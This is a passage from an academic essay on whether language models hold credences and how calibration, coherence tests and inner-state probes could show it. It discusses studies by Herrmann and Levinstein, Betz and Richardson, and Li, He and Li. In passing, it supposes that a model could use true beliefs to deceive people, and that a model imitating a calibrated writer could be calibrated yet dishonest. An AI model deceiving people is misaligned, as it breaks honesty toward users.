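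They argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean this literally and are trying to measure those credences. When researchers say that a model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, the proposition is about a film, so the claim can't be shorthand for one about the next token. Nor is it a loose way of saying that they got a useful figure out of the model, since many of them say that they want honest models, and a model can report its confidence honestly only if it has some.

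Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but think the evidence is inconclusive. For example, a model given commands such as "move left" can navigate a simulated space and then describe it. Degrees of confidence about the space would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language, and nobody has shown that the first explanation is better. The model's own reports of confidence don't help much, because developers trained it to reproduce the way people talk.

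Even if models have credences, current methods may not find them. A model generates its stated confidence by random sampling, so any single report may differ from its credence by chance. How often its answers agree over many trials depends on settings the user chooses, such as whether to exclude unlikely tokens. Keeling and Street accept that using the training temperature and allowing every token may be a natural choice, but they don't know of any mechanism that would make the resulting frequencies match the model's credences.

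Token probabilities raise a different problem. Hofweber and colleagues use a formula to turn the probabilities that a model will agree or disagree with a claim into a credence. Keeling and Street object to rules like this because an answer of "probably" also expresses an attitude to the claim. If "yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them. Hofweber and colleagues would leave out answers that comment on the model's own certainty, so that researchers can check separately whether those comments match its credences. This doesn't answer Keeling and Street's further objection that the probabilities can change when a user asks "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" instead of "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?"

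Picking the method that gives the best-calibrated figures is sensible if researchers only want useful probabilities. But as a way of measuring credences, it would hide any overconfidence, just as setting a quiz-taker's credence equal to her share of right answers would.

### Imitating a calibrated speaker

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans pointed out in 2022 that a model imitating a calibrated individual could be calibrated and still, in a way, dishonest. Suppose a model is trained on twenty years of newspaper columns in which a well-calibrated forecaster describes the pressure and wind and then gives a chance of rain. The model learns that she usually writes "70%" after a falling barometer and a west wind, and it does the same. Its figures are as well calibrated as hers, but they reflect her confidence and not its own.

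Imitation explains calibration less well when the figures are about the model's own answers. Suppose that people who write "I'm 95% sure" after a multiplication have usually checked it on a calculator, and are right 95% of the time. A model that copies the phrase but gets only 60% of its multiplications right will be badly overconfident. Its figures are calibrated only if they match how often its own answers are right. Calibration is therefore harder to explain by imitation when a model is good at different things from the people who wrote its training text.

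### How much a result should change someone's mind

The following numbers are invented. Suppose someone thinks there is a probability of 0.3 that a certain model has credences. She first tests its calibration on questions like those in its training data. She thinks that training on log loss would make it well calibrated there with probability 0.8, whether or not it has credences. If it does well, the probability that it has credences is

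(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.3,

so the result changes nothing. She then tests it on unfamiliar questions. Here she thinks that it would be well calibrated with probability 0.5 if it had credences and 0.1 if it didn't. If it does well, the probability rises to

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.68.

If it does badly, the probability falls to 0.19. The second test is more informative although the model is less likely to pass it.

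For base models that answer directly, the explanation from log loss does make ordinary calibration like the result of the first test. A base model should be calibrated if no easily learned adjustment would lower its loss, and we can state that condition without referring to credences. Someone might argue that a network can meet the condition only by forming credences, because nothing as simple as the rain formula, which meets it without them, could cover every subject. If so, learning how a model was trained and how well it predicts text should already make us more confident that it has credences, and finding that it is also calibrated would add very little. The smallest base models in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests were also about as well calibrated as much larger ones, so calibration doesn't seem to depend on abilities that only large models have.

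The explanation from log loss doesn't cover models that reason step by step or that developers have trained on rewards. Good calibration in such a model is more surprising and could be better evidence of credences, unless the developers rewarded the model for calibration. Suppose our tester thinks it equally likely that they did or didn't. If they did, she thinks the model would be calibrated on her questions with probability 0.8, whether or not it has credences. If they didn't, the probability is 0.5 with credences and 0.1 without, as before. Averaging gives 0.65 and 0.45, so a good result raises her probability that the model has credences only from 0.3 to 0.38. A calibration score is therefore more useful to someone who knows the model's training history.

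The testers should also write the questions after the developers have finished, as with subgroups, and the questions should be unlike any that people have answered, so that the model has little to imitate. Even then, a model could be calibrated by giving every open problem in mathematics the same base rate, such as 10%, so a convincing result would also need good resolution. The model tested on open conjectures had some resolution but poor calibration.

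### Standards for a state inside the model

Calibration tests usually measure a model's outputs, whereas a credence would be a state inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree, that an inner state should meet before we call it belief-like.

The first standard is accuracy. Researchers decode the state, usually with a probe, on questions where they expect the model to have true beliefs. If the state is a credence, its values should score well on a proper scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest in a footnote that researchers could add a calibration requirement by using claims the model couldn't know, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, for which a suitable credence is about 0.5.

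They choose accuracy over reasonableness as the standard, partly because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading much of the internet. Accuracy is easier to apply, but it can be unfair to a model whose training text was misleading, for the same reasons that Dorst thinks calibration tests can be unfair to people.

Accuracy isn't enough because other properties coincide with truth on any set of test questions. In an earlier study, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". The probes were right more than 80% of the time on one set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes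 had apparently detected a property that coincided with truth only in sentences without "not".

The second standard is coherence. The values should roughly obey the laws of probability, stay the same when someone rewords a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Coherence isn't enough either, because values that tracked whether most Westerners believe a sentence could pass many of the same checks.

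The third standard, uniformity, requires the model to represent truth the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about plants. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against this, because the patterns of activity for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements even when both were about cities.

The fourth standard is that the model should use the state to determine what it writes, as a believer would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, then altering the inner state that supposedly represents "umbrellas help keep people dry", moving it towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. A general test of use is harder, because a model could use the same true beliefs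 to inform people or to deceive them, and its answers would be very different in the two cases.

Calibration bears directly only on accuracy, and only on part of it, since a proper scoring rule also rewards resolution. It can reveal some kinds of incoherence, but a model can be calibrated on a set of claims and on their negations even if its probabilities for each pair don't sum to 1. A calibrated model could also handle geography and history by two unrelated methods, and calibration has no bearing on use. Measuring the calibration of a probe instead of the model's answers wouldn't rule out rival explanations. If researchers train the probe on labelled statements with log loss, its probabilities may be calibrated for the same reason as the rain formula's.

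### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

Coherence tests can provide some evidence that calibration doesn't, but researchers disagree about what a failure would mean. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish irrational things, which fail to meet the standards of rationality, from arational things, which aren't subject to them. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, whereas a toaster is arational. They think base models, which are trained only to predict text, are generally arational. People's beliefs should contain no contradictions because the world they learn from contains none. A base model learns from texts that contradict one another, so requiring it to be coherent would go against what it is supposed to learn. Once developers train a model to be truthful, its credences should be coherent, for the reasons Joyce gave.

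On Hofweber and colleagues' definition, a model whose credences in a claim and its negation don't sum to 1 is less rational but still has credences. But their formula produces a number even for a model that merely predicts popular answers, so it can't help show that a model has credences. Herrmann and Levinstein's view is more useful here. They don't expect perfect coherence, which people lack too, but they think that the less coherent a state is, the less sense it makes to call it belief-like.

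Hofweber and colleagues trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose inconsistency they could measure, so that they could tell a failure of rationality from faithful learning of inconsistent text. The model's probabilities seemed to track how inconsistent the text was, which they think largely supports the idea that rational norms affect models. But a system that only predicts text would do the same, so the result doesn't favour the view that the model has credences over the view that it only predicts text. When the researchers tried to change the model's beliefs, the results fell far short of what Bayes' theorem requires.

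Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, had more control over the text because they invented the language. It has 200 names and two relations, which can be read as "comes before" and "comes after". Fifteen simulated authors each had a consistent opinion about the order of some of the names, and they agreed about between 5% and 75% of the names, depending on the experiment. Betz and Richardson generated 60 collections of 100,000 texts in this way and trained a separate network on each. They took a network's credence in "a comes before b" to be the probability it gave to "comes before" as the missing words between the names.

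The networks nearly always gave a sentence and its negation probabilities that summed to 1. This is less impressive than it sounds. The negation of "a comes before b" is "a comes after b", and both probabilities come from the same softmax, so they sum to nearly 1 as long as the network gives little probability to anything else.

Other checks were more demanding. One was that the order of the preceding sentences shouldn't affect a credence. Another was the rule

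credence in A given B × credence in B = credence in B given A × credence in A.

If a network's credences in A and B are 0.5 and 0.4, and its credence in A given B is 0.8, its credence in B given A must be 0.64 for the four to be consistent. The networks did badly on both checks, even though every text they were trained on was consistent.

Betz and Richardson then trained each network on its own output. In each of 300 rounds, the network started from sentences it was confident of, generated continuations and trained on a selection of them, together with some of the original text. Its credences became more coherent. It also became less likely to doubt that a comes before c while being confident that a comes before b and b comes before c.

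Finally, the researchers gave each network a sentence that contradicted something all its authors had agreed on. Networks that continued to train on their own writing came to believe the new sentence. Their other credences moved part of the way towards the values their earlier credences implied if the sentence were true. Betz and Richardson call these networks at most "noisy Bayesian agents". Networks that trained on the new sentence alone became badly incoherent. When networks trained on it together with a fixed record of their earlier beliefs, violations of the ordering rule more than quadrupled.

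This is better evidence of something like credences than calibration on familiar text would be. The authors disagreed with one another, so a network couldn't become coherent just by copying them all, and it improved by working on its own output. But the authors' texts contained examples of the correct inferences, and the researchers designed the self-training to reinforce the consequences of the network's confident beliefs. The experiment therefore shows that a network trained to fill gaps in text can acquire fairly coherent probabilities, but it doesn't show that ordinary language models have them.

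Li, He and Li, whose comparison of Qwen3.8-27B's token and stated probabilities came up earlier, tested systems that people use. They took 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For the sentence pairs, the labels were that the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They asked ten logically related questions about each item. Besides Qwen3.8-27B, they tested Jev, a system from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. TypeSafe says it trained Jev by reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions.

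| | Jev | Qwen, token probabilities | Qwen, stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between 1 and the sum for a label and its negation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum for the three labels, asked about separately | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| Label and negation both above or both below 50% (of 480 pairs) | 32 | 200 | 57 |

Jev was the most coherent on the first check, but its errors were too large to be random variation between calls, which would have produced a gap of only about 0.013. Most of its error came from giving too much probability to single labels. It gave them 0.38 on average, but coherent probabilities for three labels must average one third. This is also miscalibration, so a calibration test on those questions would detect it, but a test that asked Jev to choose among the three labels would not, because its probabilities for a choice always sum to 1.

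Qwen's stated probabilities were incoherent, but an average would hide this because the probabilities it gave to single labels were almost exactly right overall. Li, He and Li also cite research in which methods that reduced a model's calibration error left its incoherence unchanged.

A system that gave every label a probability of 1/3 and every negation 2/3 would pass all these checks without knowing anything, just as a forecaster who always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated. Coherence is therefore useful evidence only when a system's probabilities also distinguish one case from another. Li, He and Li tested only one language model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. They mention a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to 1 almost perfectly, so incoherence as large as they found may not be typical of leading models.

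### What a bad result is evidence of

Suppose a model says that it is 90% sure of a large set of answers, and 60% of them are right. As with C's forecasts of rain, it may have credences of about 0.9 that are too high, or credences of about 0.6 that it reports badly. Unlike C, it may also have none. Other observations could distinguish these cases:

| Observation | No credences | Credences held badly | Credences reported badly |
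|---|---|---|---|
| Other ways of reading its confidence | No stable figure | About 90% | About 60% |
| How often it checks its answers or declines to answer | Unrelated to confidence | As would suit 90% | As would suit 60% |
| Response to strong new evidence | No consistent pattern | Its figures and its choices change appropriately | Its choices change appropriately, even if its figures don't |

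Some evidence suggests that models report confidence badly. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, used controlled stories to test whether models choose expressions of uncertainty that fit the evidence. The models' performance was limited and not robust, so "probably" may not mean the same thing from a model as from a person. In Li, He and Li's study, 70% of Qwen's 960 stated probabilities were either 0.95 or 0.05. If Qwen had more finely graded credences, reporting them this way would lose most of that detail.

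Because Qwen's token probabilities and stated probabilities err in opposite directions, Li, He and Li conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the method and not from the model's underlying judgment. The opposite errors would fit a model that has credences which both methods measure poorly. But they would also fit a model that has no single state behind the two sets of figures and merely responds to each kind of question separately. Researchers could check whether one set of figures predicts the other after a fixed correction, as C's exaggerated forecasts of rain predict B's. If it does, that would suggest the two sets have a common source.

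Betz and Richardson's networks are a better example of credences held badly, if they have credences at all. After the first stage of training, their probabilities conflicted with one another, but further training on text they had generated removed much of the conflict without adding any information about the order of the names. Their probabilities already contained much of what was needed to correct them, as a person's beliefs do when the person finds a mistake by rethinking a question.

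It is hardest to show that a model has no credences, because researchers who looked in the wrong place would also find no stable figure. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that whether a model seems to represent truth in a uniform way depends partly on the tools researchers have for finding the representation. The failure of a single probe at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks credences. The case would be much stronger if the model's stated figures, token probabilities and inner activity were unrelated to one another, and if none of them predicted what the model did next or changed in a sensible direction when it received strong evidence.
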